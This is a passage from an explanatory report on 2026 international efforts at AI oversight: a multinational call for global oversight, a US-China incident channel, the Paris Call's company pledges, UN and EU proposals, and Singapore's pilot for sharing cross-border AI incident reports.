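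Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission were the first to sign the call. The United States and China had not signed when Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) covered it in late September. Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) put the number of countries at about 30 by 2 November.

Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. The channel could carry an urgent warning between the countries that produce most of the leading models. But it would help with the faulty update only if one of the governments knew about it, and nothing announced so far seems to require companies to tell either government.

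The Paris Call is the only one of these initiatives that companies have signed. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) describes it as a pledge to test leading models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings when something serious goes wrong. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta, and that the Call sets no common risk limits. A developer that learned of the missing "not" might therefore disagree with its competitors about whether the fault was serious enough to share.

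António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked for a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The European Union is also seeking a wider agreement. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the UN, and expects more international incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). An agreement without the United States would still have some force, because American developers must follow EU law when they sell models in Europe, but it would do much less for the users in California.

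Singapore's plan comes closest to the reporting system this example requires. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong had already called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems, as Zaidi (2026) reported in *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*. In the more modest pilot, governments, businesses and other users of AI would share information about serious failures and near misses, including those no current law requires anyone to report. Most existing information comes from developers, so the pilot would add evidence from the organisations that see the harm.

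Participants in the pilot would first agree on categories and which details to record, then test secure ways to exchange reports. If they recorded the model's version, even a few countries could learn whether reports can be matched across borders. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) notes that Finland and Norway promised expert talks on AI safety among interested countries but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.
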